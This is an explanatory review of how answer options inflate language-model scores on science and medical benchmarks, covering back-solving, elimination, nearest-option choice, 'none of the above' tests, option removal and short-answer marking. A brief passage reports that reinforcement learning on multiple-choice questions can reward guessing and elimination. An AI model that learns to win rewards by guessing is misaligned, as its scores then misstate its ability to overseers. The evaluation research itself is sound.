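Answer cueing is any help the options give towards the correct answer beyond blind guessing. Some of this help comes from clues within the list. A test-taker who has also read the question has more ways to earn the mark, because they can check each option against the question's conditions.

### Four shortcuts on the falling stone

Suppose a question asks how long a stone takes to fall 45 m from rest, with g = 10 m/s², and the options are 1.5 s, 3 s, 4.5 s and 9 s. Someone who remembers that the distance fallen is 5t² can put each option into that formula. The results are 11.25 m, 45 m, 101.25 m and 405 m, so the answer is 3 s. This method, called back-solving, still requires the law of motion but skips the rearranging and the square root, so a student who would have forgotten the root and answered 9 s now gets the mark. It saves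 one line of algebra here, but it saves much more work when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, anyone who can differentiate can check a proposed integral, however hard it was to derive.

A test-taker can eliminate options with only rough knowledge. Checking units would eliminate an option such as "30 m/s", but every option here is in seconds. Checking sizes eliminates two of them. After 1.5 s the stone is moving at 15 m/s, so it has fallen at most 22.5 m of the 45 m, which rules out 1.5 s. After one second it has fallen 5 m and is moving at 10 m/s, so the other 40 m takes less than 4 s, which rules out 9 s. A test-taker who then guesses between 3 s and 4.5 s can expect half a mark without solving the problem.

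Choosing the nearest option can turn a wrong result into a correct answer. A student who misreads the height as 40 m gets √8, or about 2.8 s, sees that it isn't an option, and picks 3 s. The same 2.8 s would get no credit as a short answer.

Test-takers may also recheck their working when their result is not among the options. Someone who forgets the ½ in h = ½gt² gets √4.5, or about 2.1 s, which is not listed. They lose the mark if they pick the nearest option, 1.5 s, but reach 3 s if they go back and find their mistake. A student who gets 9 s sees it among the options and has no reason to look again, so distractors based on common mistakes remove this warning.

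Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve … SAT-Mathematics Items*, observed this in people. They gave students the same word problems from the SAT, the American college admission test, with and without options. The format mattered more for individual questions than for the test as a whole. Where it made a large difference, the options often left out the wrong answers students had first reached, so students learned they had made a mistake, or could pick the right option from an estimate.

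### Which shortcuts are scientific skills

Even without a list of options, scientists substitute a proposed answer back into an equation, check units and ask whether a number is plausible. Students in the SAT study also often estimated an answer and checked it against the question when they had no options. Balepur and colleagues regard ruling out false options as one of the skills that multiple-choice questions are meant to test.

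The list guarantees that one of a few candidates is correct. Back-solving the stone problem shows that the student knows how falling distance depends on time, but not that they could have found 3 s unaided. Ruling out 9 s is sound physics, but getting from there to 3 s depends on only two options being left. The student who goes back over the working for 2.1 s shows skill in finding the error, but knew to look for one because 2.1 s was not an option. A physicist without a list would have to notice the error another way, perhaps by calculating that a stone falls only 22.5 m in that time. Choosing the nearest option shows the least skill, since a wrong result gets full marks.

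How much this matters depends on how people use the models. Raman and colleagues cite a study of user conversations with ChatGPT in which requests resembling multiple-choice questions made up only 7.2% of tasks.

### The experiment of Raman and colleagues

A multiple-choice score doesn't reveal how the model reached its answers, so Raman and colleagues varied when, and whether, it saw the options. Their 27 models ranged from a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to OpenAI's o3. The 15 benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to GPQA Diamond. Besides the test with hidden questions, they used these conditions:

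| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options first | Reads the question and the options, reasons, then chooses |
| No options | Reads only the question, reasons, then writes an answer |
| Options last | Reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and chooses |
| Options last, one replaced | The same, but "No other option is correct" takes the place of one option |

As in the test with hidden questions, the replaced option was the correct one a quarter of the time.

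When the options came last, ordinary models had to name a letter without further reasoning. Reasoning models cannot answer that way, so they reasoned again after seeing the options and could use the same shortcuts as before. The exception was Qwen3, because the researchers could switch off its reasoning for the second step.

Some questions make no sense without their options, so Raman and colleagues deleted those that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or whose stem was an unfinished sentence. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For the comparison with no options, they also dropped every question whose reference answer their marking program could not read.

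### Measuring the gain beyond guessing

Let A_MC be a model's score when it sees the options first, A_FT its score when it writes free answers, and k the number of options. Raman and colleagues define the excess as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

If the model guesses blindly on every question it can't answer freely, the formula for blind guessing predicts a multiple-choice score of

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = A_FT(k − 1)/k + 1/k

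The excess E is the observed score A_MC minus the score predicted from free answers plus blind guessing.

For example, a model that scores 55% without options and 90% with four options gains 35 points. Blind guessing on the 45% it missed would add 45/4 = 11.25 points, so E is 23.75 points. Dividing E by 1 − 1/k gives the difference in chance-corrected scores, which here is 86.7% − 55% = 31.7 points.

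Since A_MC cannot exceed 100%, E cannot exceed (1 − A_FT)(1 − 1/k), so a model that does well without options has little room to show a gain. This limits comparisons between models. Raman and colleagues found the largest excesses among reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and they attribute this partly to nearly all reasoning models scoring above 90% with options.

### What the options added

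The models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and reasoning models gained even more. But o3 could have gained at most 23 points, because it scored 77.34% without options. After the correction for guessing, nearly every model still did better with options.

Choosing the nearest option explains only part of the gain. Among the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them, it picked the option closest to its own wrong result about 23% of the time. Some weaker models did this far more often. The share was 86% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, but 21% for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Raman and colleagues did not separate the remaining cases into back-solving, elimination and rechecking the working.

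When a model's result is not listed, the option it picks is also weak evidence of what mistake it made. A model that gets 2.1 s for the stone and picks 1.5 s appears to have used the landing speed for the whole fall, when it actually left out the ½. Raman and colleagues often found such mismatches. In the summary of the 2026 conference version of their paper, they conclude that a model's wrong option is a poor guide to its actual error.

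Training may encourage these habits. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues, in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, warn that this training can reward random guessing and simple elimination when it uses multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a solved problem.

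### How far to trust the gaps

The marking of free answers makes the gaps look wider than they are. Raman and colleagues marked answers with a program rather than a language model. For numbers, it rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the response has and requires an exact match. If the stone question left out the value of g, a model using 9.8 m/s² would answer 3.03 s, and the program would mark this wrong against a reference answer of 3. Given the options, the same model would pick 3 s and be right. The experiment would count this as a gain from the options, although the model solved the problem both times. For formulas, the program checks whether the two expressions are algebraically equal. It cannot judge whether two phrases mean the same thing.

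A second comparison depends less on this program, because both of its conditions end with the choice of a letter. In one, the model sees the options before it reasons. In the other, it sees them only after it has finished reasoning. Some models solved a question freely and then chose the wrong letter, at rates that Raman and colleagues put between under 1% for Llama 3 8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. They therefore counted an options-last answer as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right. They also reduced each model's options-first score by what it could score with the options alone, but reduced its options-last score by only 1/k. Both adjustments make it harder to find a gain from seeing the options first. Even so, all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they could reason with the options in view. This is better evidence than the 30-to-40-point gaps,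 and it supports the paper's advice to let a model finish its reasoning before it sees the options.

An earlier experiment found much less benefit from options beyond what guessing would give. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 grade-school word problems with and without options and checked the reasoning by hand. Each list had four numbers and a final option, "Something else", which was never correct in one version. In that version, GPT-4o scored 91.3% with options and 92.0% without, and GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% and 79.6%. If GPT-3.5 had guessed blindly among the five options on the problems it missed without them, its expected score would also be 83.7%. Four of the five models scored within three points of the score predicted for them in this way. The fifth, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, did far worse with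 options.

Several differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Song and colleagues included no reasoning models. Their option lists contained distractors only 5% and 20% away from the correct number, which makes choosing the nearest option riskier and rough estimates less useful. Raman and colleagues also used word problems of this type, but they took distractors from other models' wrong answers and pooled results from very different benchmarks. Their figure of 30 to 40 points is an average over those benchmarks, so it cannot be used to correct scores on any one of them.

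### Taking away the right option

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" should separate test-takers who solve a problem from those who pick the nearest option, but not from those who carefully back-solve. On the stone question, someone who derived 3 s finds it missing and chooses "none". A careful back-solver also chooses "none", because 5t² doesn't equal 45 for any of the remaining times.

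Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" also rewards some mistakes. The student who forgot the ½ and got 2.1 s doesn't find that answer among the options, chooses "none of the above" and gets the mark. Something similar happened in Song and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o scored 97.7% when "Something else" was correct on every question, compared with 92.0% without options. In about 11% of its faulty outputs on multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned wrongly but correctly chose "Something else".

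Other models made the opposite error. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the same questions but chose "Something else" on only 16.7%. Like the other weaker models, it often picked the number closest to its own result, even when that result was right. Changing the wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to 32.3%. A model that calculates correctly can therefore score low on such a test because it tends to pick one of the numbers offered.

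The same caution applies to the result of Raman and colleagues. Reasoning models lost 2 to 15 points when they reasoned first and then chose from a list that might lack the correct answer. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 chose "No other option is correct" on 58% of the questions where that was the right choice and on 6% of the others. If the correct answer is missing from a quarter of the questions, failing to choose that option on 42% of them can by itself lower the score by about 10 points. The loss shows that models do better when the correct answer is among the options, but not how much of an ordinary score depends on this.

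In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options" in every question of a medical test. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from about 91% to 64%. Changing only a quarter of the questions would have lowered its score by about 7 points, in the middle of the range that Raman and colleagues report. The same model scored about 86% when it wrote free answers, so on many of the questions it missed after the change, it could produce the right answer but did not choose "None of the provided options".

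More recent models still have this problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested models on questions with the correct answer removed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered these least often, but it still answered 31% of those from MMLU-Pro and 38% of those from GPQA. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions on every benchmark.

Models can be much less likely to choose a correct "none of the above" when the other options are tempting. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports tests, none of them in science, in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. Models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. With the question's own distractors, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a collection of general knowledge questions, and 7% to 37% of the time on a set of legal cases from the European Court of Human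 Rights.

### When the options mislead

Options can also lower a score by offering a wrong answer that the test-taker would not have thought of. Cocchieri and colleagues asked 11 models each medical question in seven versions. Two were the original question and the same question with no options. In the other five, they moved the correct option to last place, removed the letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three incorrect options, or removed the correct option.

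GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 90% when only the order or labels of the options changed, but it got all seven versions right on just 58% of the questions, which a single score would not show. Most of the inconsistent answers came from the versions with no options, without the correct option, or with instructions to choose incorrect options.

Small models did better without options. Llama3-Med42-8B, a model trained on medical text, scored about 72% without options and 65% with them. Blind guessing should have raised 72% to 79%, so the model's excess was about −14 points. GPT-5-mini's excess was only about +1 point. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors can hinder small models' reasoning, while large models benefit from the multiple-choice format.

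The marking may explain some of the difference from the results of Raman and colleagues. In *ReMedQA* a language model matched each free answer to one of the original options, and a second model judged the answers that matched none. A marker that sees the options can give credit for an answer that is only close to the correct one. Human checkers agreed with the matching in 95.5% of 300 cases. A medical expert found 81% of the second model's verdicts fully correct, but this second model judged at most 10% of the answers. The subject also matters, because a medical diagnosis cannot be checked by substituting it into an equation.

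Reasoning models can also do worse when they see the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what one character in a story believes about another's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the scores of reasoning models, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When they saw the options, the reasoning models often stopped working through the story in order and looked for reasons to justify one option or another. As with the medical questions, a model can't test an option here by calculation.

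The length of the list affects how strongly each distractor draws a model away from the correct option. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) measured this on lists of 2 to 35 options for two models that score all the options in one pass, without written reasoning. The odds of a right answer were inversely proportional to the number of distractors raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. The power would be 1 if every distractor competed equally and independently with the correct option, so the odds fell more slowly than independent competition would predict. At these rates, a model that is right 90% of the time with two options would be right 57% to 67% of the time with ten, compared with 50% under independent competition. Adding options also made the models favor the correct option more strongly over a given distractor, so a distractor's pull depends on the rest of the list. Moving the correct option to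 another position had little effect.

### Cueing in medical exams

Medical schools have studied cueing closely because doctors must diagnose patients without a list of possible diagnoses to choose from. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, gave 375 Dutch medical students the same questions in both formats. Each student took the two formats in random order and could not return to the first part after starting the second.

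In a course on abdominal diseases, students who began with four-option questions averaged 70.0%, and those who began with short-answer questions averaged 51.6%. If the second group had guessed blindly among four options on the questions they missed, they would have averaged 51.6 + 48.4/4 = 63.7%. Luck could therefore explain about 12 points of the 18-point gap. The remaining gap of about 6 points, with a standard error of 3, is far smaller than the gains Raman and colleagues report for language models.

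The typical student who took the short answers first got about 21% of the questions wrong without options and then right with them, which van Wijk and colleagues call positive cueing. This figure includes lucky guesses, which alone would produce about 12%. Negative cueing, a correct short answer followed by a wrong choice of option, occurred on about 4% of the questions.

Seeing the options also helped students on later short-answer questions. In the other course, on metabolism, students who took the short-answer questions first averaged 57.0% on them, compared with 72.3% for those who had already taken the multiple-choice version. The wording sometimes differed between versions, but students were randomly assigned to the groups, so most of the 15-point difference probably comes from having seen the options. Researchers comparing formats should therefore ask the open-ended version first or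 use separate groups. With language models, starting a new conversation for each format avoids the problem.

Van Wijk and colleagues summarize earlier British studies that found gaps of similar size. In one, students averaged 69.7% with options and 52.4% without. Across 20 medical schools, scores with options were 21% higher.

Researchers disagree about what such gaps mean, and *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* sets out both sides. Sam and colleagues, who ran the British studies, regard using cues to rule out distractors as an exam technique that does not improve a student's ability to diagnose patients. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten accept that options give cues, but conclude that the format has less effect on what a test measures than people tend to think. Both views can be right if cueing raises everyone's score by a similar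 amount and so barely changes their ranking.

*Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites an 11-point advantage for multiple-choice over open-ended questions and suggests that examiners could adjust grades to allow for it. That adjustment may suit an exam's average, but it would be badly wrong for some individual questions. On one of the Dutch questions, 62.5% of a group of students got the answer wrong without options and right with them, compared with about 14% on the typical question in the same course.

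## What happens to science scores when the options are removed

Taking away a question's options removes all the help they give, including lucky guesses and back-solving. Several groups of researchers have removed the options from whole tests while keeping the questions the same. Scores have usually fallen, by 2 to 45 points. Part of the fall comes from questions that lose some of their meaning without their options.

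### GPQA without its options

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 18 models questions from GPQA Diamond with the options deleted. Five language models compared each response with the reference answer and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. No model judged its own responses, and a tie counted as wrong. Some models used up their length limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so Chen asked them again with higher limits. After these retries, 79 of 130 questions had a graded answer from every model.

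Eleven of the 18 models had also taken the test with options. On the same questions, their mean score was 66% with options and 51% without. A model that can answer 51% of the questions without options and guesses blindly among four options on the rest should score 51 + 49/4 ≈ 63%. Guessing therefore explains about 12 of the 15 points, and the remaining 3 points amount to about two questions out of 79.

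The best score fell from 91% to 77% without the options. Guessing would raise 77% to 83%, which leaves 8 points unexplained, but this comparison is rough. The best model with options may not be the best without them, and the highest of 11 scores is usually a little better than that model would score on average. On 79 questions, a score of 77% also has a standard error of almost 5 points. The 8 points are only six or seven questions, so another set of questions could easily give a different figure.

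Other conversions of GPQA have produced larger falls. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) turned 447 GPQA questions into short-answer questions. Models averaged 48% with options and about 21% without. Chandak and colleagues kept only the 126 Diamond questions that two of them judged answerable without options. The scores of the 17 models they tested fell by more than 20 points, and the best reached 60%. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite all of GPQA Diamond as open-ended questions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 60.0% on the original and 25.8% on the rewritten version, GPQA-General.

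| Test-taker and questions | With options | Without options | Predicted from blind guessing | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 models, 79 Diamond questions | 66% | 51% | 63% | 3 points |
| Best of the 11, same questions | 91% | 77% | 83% | 8 points |
| Best models, 126 filtered Diamond questions | over 80% | 60% | 70% | over 10 points |
| Mean of Ackerman's models, 447 GPQA questions | 48% | 21% | 41% | 7 points |
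| GPT-4o, GPQA-General | 50% | 22% | 42% | 8 points |
| o1-mini, GPQA-General | 60% | 26% | 44% | 16 points |

The excess, the score with options minus the predicted score, is small for Chen's 11 models. This is surprising because Chen describes no step that removes questions unsuited to the short-answer format. One reason may be that the 79 questions are the easier ones. Each of the other 51 was missing at least one model's answer because of a length limit or a refusal, and the models that answered them scored far lower. Chen also left out model versions built purely for long reasoning, the kind that gained most from options in the experiment by Raman and colleagues.

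Tempting distractors may also make the excess look smaller than it is. If the models guessed correctly on only 15% of the questions they couldn't answer, instead of 25%, a score of 51% without options would predict 58% with options, and the excess would be 8 points instead of 3.

### Questions that every model misses

Without options, all 18 of Chen's models missed the same 10 of the 79 questions, so no system that picks one of the 18 models' answers could score above 87% on them. With options, each of 130 Diamond questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models in a larger pool. Chen concludes that the open-ended format, rather than the subject, makes models fail on the same questions.

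Adding options would hide questions that no model can answer, even if nothing else changed. When 18 models guess blindly among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. If ten questions were beyond every model, at least one model would almost certainly get each of them right by luck. Chen acknowledges that guessing makes joint failure rare. The ten questions may therefore have been just as hard with options.

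The number of questions that no model answers correctly depends heavily on the marking. It would be 19 if all the judges had to accept a response, and only 3 if one judge were enough. Even with the majority rule, the uncertainty range for the share of such questions is 6% to 22%.

A question that every model gets wrong may be a bad question. Chandak and colleagues rejected 72 of the 198 Diamond questions as unsuited to the short-answer format. At that rate, about 29 of Chen's 79 questions would be unsuitable, and these could include all ten that every model got wrong. Only reading those ten could settle this.

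### Questions that depend on their options

Another invented question about a falling stone reads, "A stone falls from rest for more than 2 seconds before it lands. Take g as 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance. Which of these could be the height it fell from?" The options are 5 m, 10 m, 20 m and 45 m. A stone falls 5t² metres in t seconds, so it falls 20 m in 2 seconds, and only 45 m is high enough.

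Without the options, every height above 20 m is correct. A model that answers "30 m" applies the physics correctly but gets no mark, because the reference answer is 45 m. The stem is incomplete without the list of options, which narrows an unlimited set of right answers to one.

Some GPQA Diamond questions have a single right answer only when the options are given. One gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let someone tell the states apart clearly. The energy of a short-lived state is slightly uncertain, by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts (eV) for the shorter lifetime, so any much larger difference will do. Only 10⁻⁴ eV qualifies among the options, but without them 10⁻⁵ eV or 1 eV would be equally right.

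Options also show how detailed an answer should be. A test-taker asked what happens to the stone's speed as it falls might write "it increases". If the reference answer is "it increases by 10 m/s every second", that response is true but incomplete. It would earn no marks under the instructions Chandak and colleagues gave their marking model, which require a response to cover everything in the reference answer. Someone who saw four different rates in the options would have known to give a rate.

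### Filtering the questions

The simplest remedy is to drop questions that need their options. For GPQA Diamond, two members of Chandak's team rated every question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without options and on whether it had a single correct answer. They used web searches and calculators, spent about five minutes on each question and discussed their disagreements. They kept a question only if both raters gave it at least 4 on both criteria.

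MMLU-Pro was too large for the researchers to rate every question, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, first cut its 12,000 questions to 5,500. The researchers then rated 800 of these, sampled evenly across subjects, and kept 493. If that sample is typical, about 28% of MMLU-Pro passes both filters. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a less strict filter, also run by a language model, which passed 48.9% of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A check of its decisions found 4% errors in each direction.

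Filtering out questions that don't work without their options changes what the test covers. Questions with numerical answers usually remain, so engineering, physics, chemistry and mathematics make up more of the test, while the shares of law, psychology and history fall sharply. The filtered test therefore depends more on calculation. When options are given, test-takers can also back-solve calculated answers or match them to the nearest option more easily than other answers, so the score gap between formats on a filtered test may not apply to the questions that were removed.

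### Rewriting the questions

The alternative is to repair the question. The stone question has at least three repairs:

| Repair | New question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the limit | "The stone falls for more than 2 seconds. What height must it have fallen from more than?" | 20 m |
| Mark by a criterion | "Give a height that the stone could have fallen from." | Any height above 20 m |
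| Judge every option | "Could the stone have fallen from 5 m? 10 m? 20 m? 45 m?" | No, no, no, yes |

For GPQA-General, GPT-4o sorted the questions into those with one correct answer and those with many. For each question with many, it extracted a criterion from the question-writer's explanation and checked that the original correct option met it. The reference answer to the energy question became "significantly greater than 10⁻⁷ eV". Errors in an explanation can carry over into the criterion. The explanation for the energy question gives one lifetime as 10⁻¹¹ seconds, while the question gives it as 10⁻⁸. This error does not affect the threshold, but a similar one in another question could make the criterion wrong.

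Liu and colleagues built ReVeL, a system that chooses how to rewrite each multiple-choice question. In their MMLU-Pro sample, about 40% of the questions had numerical answers, and for these the rewritten question specifies the unit and form of the answer. Another 20% had a short keyword as the answer, for which the system lists acceptable synonyms. About 20% became lists of true-or-false judgments. A program can mark all of these, and a language model judges the remaining 21%, where the answer is a sentence.

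How questions are converted can matter as much as which model is tested. Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model for text and images, on MMLU-Pro questions that their filter had passed. Its score fell 26 points, from 53.4% with options to 27.6% without. On the rewritten sample, it fell 10 points, from 49.1% to 39.0%. The two sets of questions differ, but the model's scores with options were similar. The smaller drop is probably due in large part to the rewriting, which stated the unit, listed synonyms and kept some options for true-or-false judgments.

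True-or-false lists still show the options, but without the guarantee that exactly one is right. Random guessing gets all four statements in a list right one time in 16, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice question with four options. The format can be about as hard as having no options at all. Chandak and colleagues tried a similar method on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, by asking a small Qwen model about each option separately. The model scored about 50% this way and about 52% when it wrote free answers, though it often got different problems right in the two formats.

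On EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry questions with images, ReVeL turned half of the questions into true-or-false lists. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 42.0% to 36.0%, but that of R1-OneVision-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 28.9% to 4.7%. Part of that drop must be because judging every statement correctly is harder than picking one letter.

### Adding options to questions that never had them

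Adding options to short-answer questions avoids the problem of incomplete questions. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each required to have a single, indisputable answer. If adding options to these questions raises scores by more than guessing would, incomplete questions cannot be the reason.

Ackerman tested the same models with and without options on GPQA and on 500 SimpleQA questions, for which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the distractors. With options, the models averaged 48% on both sets. Without options, they averaged about 25% on the factual SimpleQA questions and 21% on the science questions in GPQA. If they had guessed blindly on the questions they couldn't answer without options, they would have averaged 44% on SimpleQA, 4 points below their actual score with options. The equivalent gap for GPQA was 7 points.

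Removing the options lowered scores by about 27 points on GPQA and 23 on SimpleQA. If the two sets were otherwise alike, incomplete questions would account for about 4 points of the GPQA drop. That estimate is weak because the sets differ in other ways and the 4-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Ackerman also left out questions that models declined to answer in the short-answer format, which raises the scores without options and makes both drops look smaller than they are.

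Liu and colleagues also added options to SimpleQA and to a version of it with images. Each question had five distractors, which GPT-4.1 produced with human help. The models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored well above what their free answers plus blind guessing among six options would predict, so the extra marks must come from the options. Recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, and distractors written by a model may also differ in style from the correct answer.

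### Calculations run as code

The largest gaps on calculation problems are in environmental science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 670 four-option problems about the atmosphere from an existing benchmark. In one version, the model chose a letter. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a short program, whose result counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference answer. The researchers also marked the results with a 20% tolerance to check whether near misses explained the gap.

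| Model | With options | Code, 5% tolerance | Code, 20% tolerance | Predicted from guessing (20% tolerance) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 71% | 23 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 65% | 15 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 59% | 29 points |

Quadrupling the tolerance added only 2 to 3 points, so strict rounding explains little of the gap, and wrong reference answers explain more. The 670 problems come from 67 templates, and Ran and colleagues found defects in the answers to 19 of them. Removing these templates raised the scores with code by 6 to 18 points but the scores with options by only 2 to 6. When the reference answer is wrong, a program that calculates correctly is marked wrong, while a model that sees the options can still pick the one marked correct.

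Without the defective templates, the gap that Ran and colleagues report after correcting for chance was 12 to 27 points. They corrected only the score with options, which makes the gap a third larger than the equivalent excess in the table. On the table's scale, the gap is 9 to 20 points.

Models earned some of these points by picking the option nearest to a wrong number they had calculated. When a model's program was far off, the model often reached the same wrong number in the multiple-choice version, and some responses even stated that the calculated value was not on the list. On problems with several parts, a model could earn the mark by choosing one letter even though its program got at least one of the quantities wrong.

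Picking the nearest option does not always give the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues describe Google's Gemma 3 27B answering an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands. The model calculated about 2.9 J/K both with and without the options, and when given them it chose 3.2 J/K as the closest. Its calculation covered only the gas, but the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the correct answer is 0.

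Writing a program adds only a small burden for strong models. On a separate set of 436 problems, their scores with code and with written working differed by no more than about 3 points. Ran and colleagues had checked that each of these problems was unambiguous and had one answer. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on solved 97.6% of them. The weaker Qwen2.5-72B solved 41.1% of them, but 19.3% of the 670 older problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that unclear problems were still lowering the scores with code on the older set.

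### Training on multiple-choice questions

The gap also depends on how developers train a model. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested them with and without answer options. On MMLU-Pro, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.5% to 47.4% with options but fell from 21.1% to 20.4% without them.

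On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the larger model gained 5 points with options and lost 4 without them, so the gap between the two formats grew from 30 points to 39. On MMLU-Pro, the same model's scores barely changed in either format.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the larger model scored 34.0% without options after training on rewritten questions, compared with 24.7% after training on multiple-choice questions. With options, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 46.8% and 47.8% respectively. Some of the advantage without options may come from practice with the style of the rewritten questions, since ReVeL produced both the training questions and the tests.

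### How much each cause explains

On GPQA, blind guessing is the largest cause of the drop in scores. It accounts for about 12 of the 15 points that Chen's 11 models lost on average, 20 of the 27 points lost in Ackerman's experiment and 19 of the 34 that o1-mini lost on GPQA-General. On the filtered Diamond questions, it accounts for at most half of the best models' loss. Guessing matters much less on tests with ten options. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on the MMLU-Pro sample and 67.6% on the rewritten version, and guessing explains only 3 points of that 17-point drop.

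Incomplete questions and marking errors can explain part of the remaining excess. If a model gives good answers to a share L of the questions but gets no marks for them, the measured excess rises by L(1 − 1/k) with k options, or three quarters of L with four. This would explain o1-mini's 16-point excess only if the model got no marks for good answers on 21% of the GPQA-General questions. That is a lot, but Chandak and colleagues judged 36% of the original questions unsuitable, and GPT-4o both rewrote the questions and checked the rewrites.

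The benefit of options beyond guessing is therefore uncertain for GPQA-General, but better-controlled comparisons still show one. Chandak and colleagues found an excess of more than 10 points after removing the incomplete questions, and Ran and colleagues found 9 to 20 points after removing the defective answers. Ackerman found about 4 points on SimpleQA, where the questions were complete from the start. Marking errors could also account for some of these points.

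Published gaps between scores with and without options vary partly because most of them include points gained by guessing. If four options help only by allowing random guesses, a model that scores 20% without options gains 20 points, and one that scores 90% gains 2.5. With ten options, the gains are 8 points and 1 point. Two studies can therefore report very different gaps even if the options help in the same way. The smallest gap that Liu and colleagues report is 1.7 points, for a small model trained on rewritten questions and tested on images of real-world scenes.

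*It is Too Many Options* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39 points lower on medical questions when the options were removed. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, so at least 14 points of the fall have another cause. Clues in the options may explain part of the rest, because the three models still averaged 6.7 points above chance when they saw only the options. People taking the same test lost 22 points, which guessing alone could explain.

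## How short answers are marked, and how often the marking is wrong

When a question has no options, a marker has to decide whether "about three seconds" means the same as "3 s". The marker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and the reference answer may be wrong. Each error changes the score without any change in what the test-taker knows.

### Comparing text, numbers and formulas

The simplest method is exact matching. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes a version in which a program removes the spaces around a response, converts it to lower case and accepts it only if it is identical to a reference answer. If the reference answer for the falling stone is "3 seconds", the program rejects "3 s". A looser program counts shared words, but this also fails on science answers. The wrong answer "9 seconds" shares half its words with "3 seconds", while the correct answer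 "three s" shares none.

Whole-number answers suit exact matching best, but the marking program still has to find the number in the response. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics test built from Korean university entrance exams, has 227 short-answer questions with whole-number answers. Its rules for extracting answers found a final answer in only 74% of 95,072 responses to these questions.

Other numbers need a tolerance. Chandak and colleagues accept an error below 1%, measured against the average of the response and the reference answer. On the stone question, using g = 9.8 m/s² gives 3.03 s, which would match a reference answer of 3 s with an error of 0.995%, but 3.0305 s would fail with an error of 1.01%. The FrontierScience marking instructions, which *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reprints, instead accept a number that agrees after rounding to one decimal place,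 such as 6.69 for 6.7. Read literally, that rule allows an error of about 0.7% on an answer of 6.7 and 17% on an answer of 0.3.

Some marking programs fail to recognize that two formulas are algebraically equal. One question in PHYBench, a physics test, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three identical balls on a smooth table, with a fourth ball on top. Each ball has weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18. PHYBench's program scores a formula by its "edit distance" from the reference answer, meaning how much of the formula would have to change to match, and it gave the model's answer 0 out of 100.

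Computer algebra handles such cases better, and Chandak and colleagues trust a rule-based library to mark MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a method that also avoids the reading problem. The model submits a short program that returns its answer as an object of a stated type, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. This works only if the question has an answer of that kind, which rules out many questions in biology and chemistry.

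### Using a language model as the marker

In answer matching, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the response matches the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tell the model to assess only the match, not whether the response is correct. They allow a more specific response, such as "Labrador" where the reference answer is "dog".

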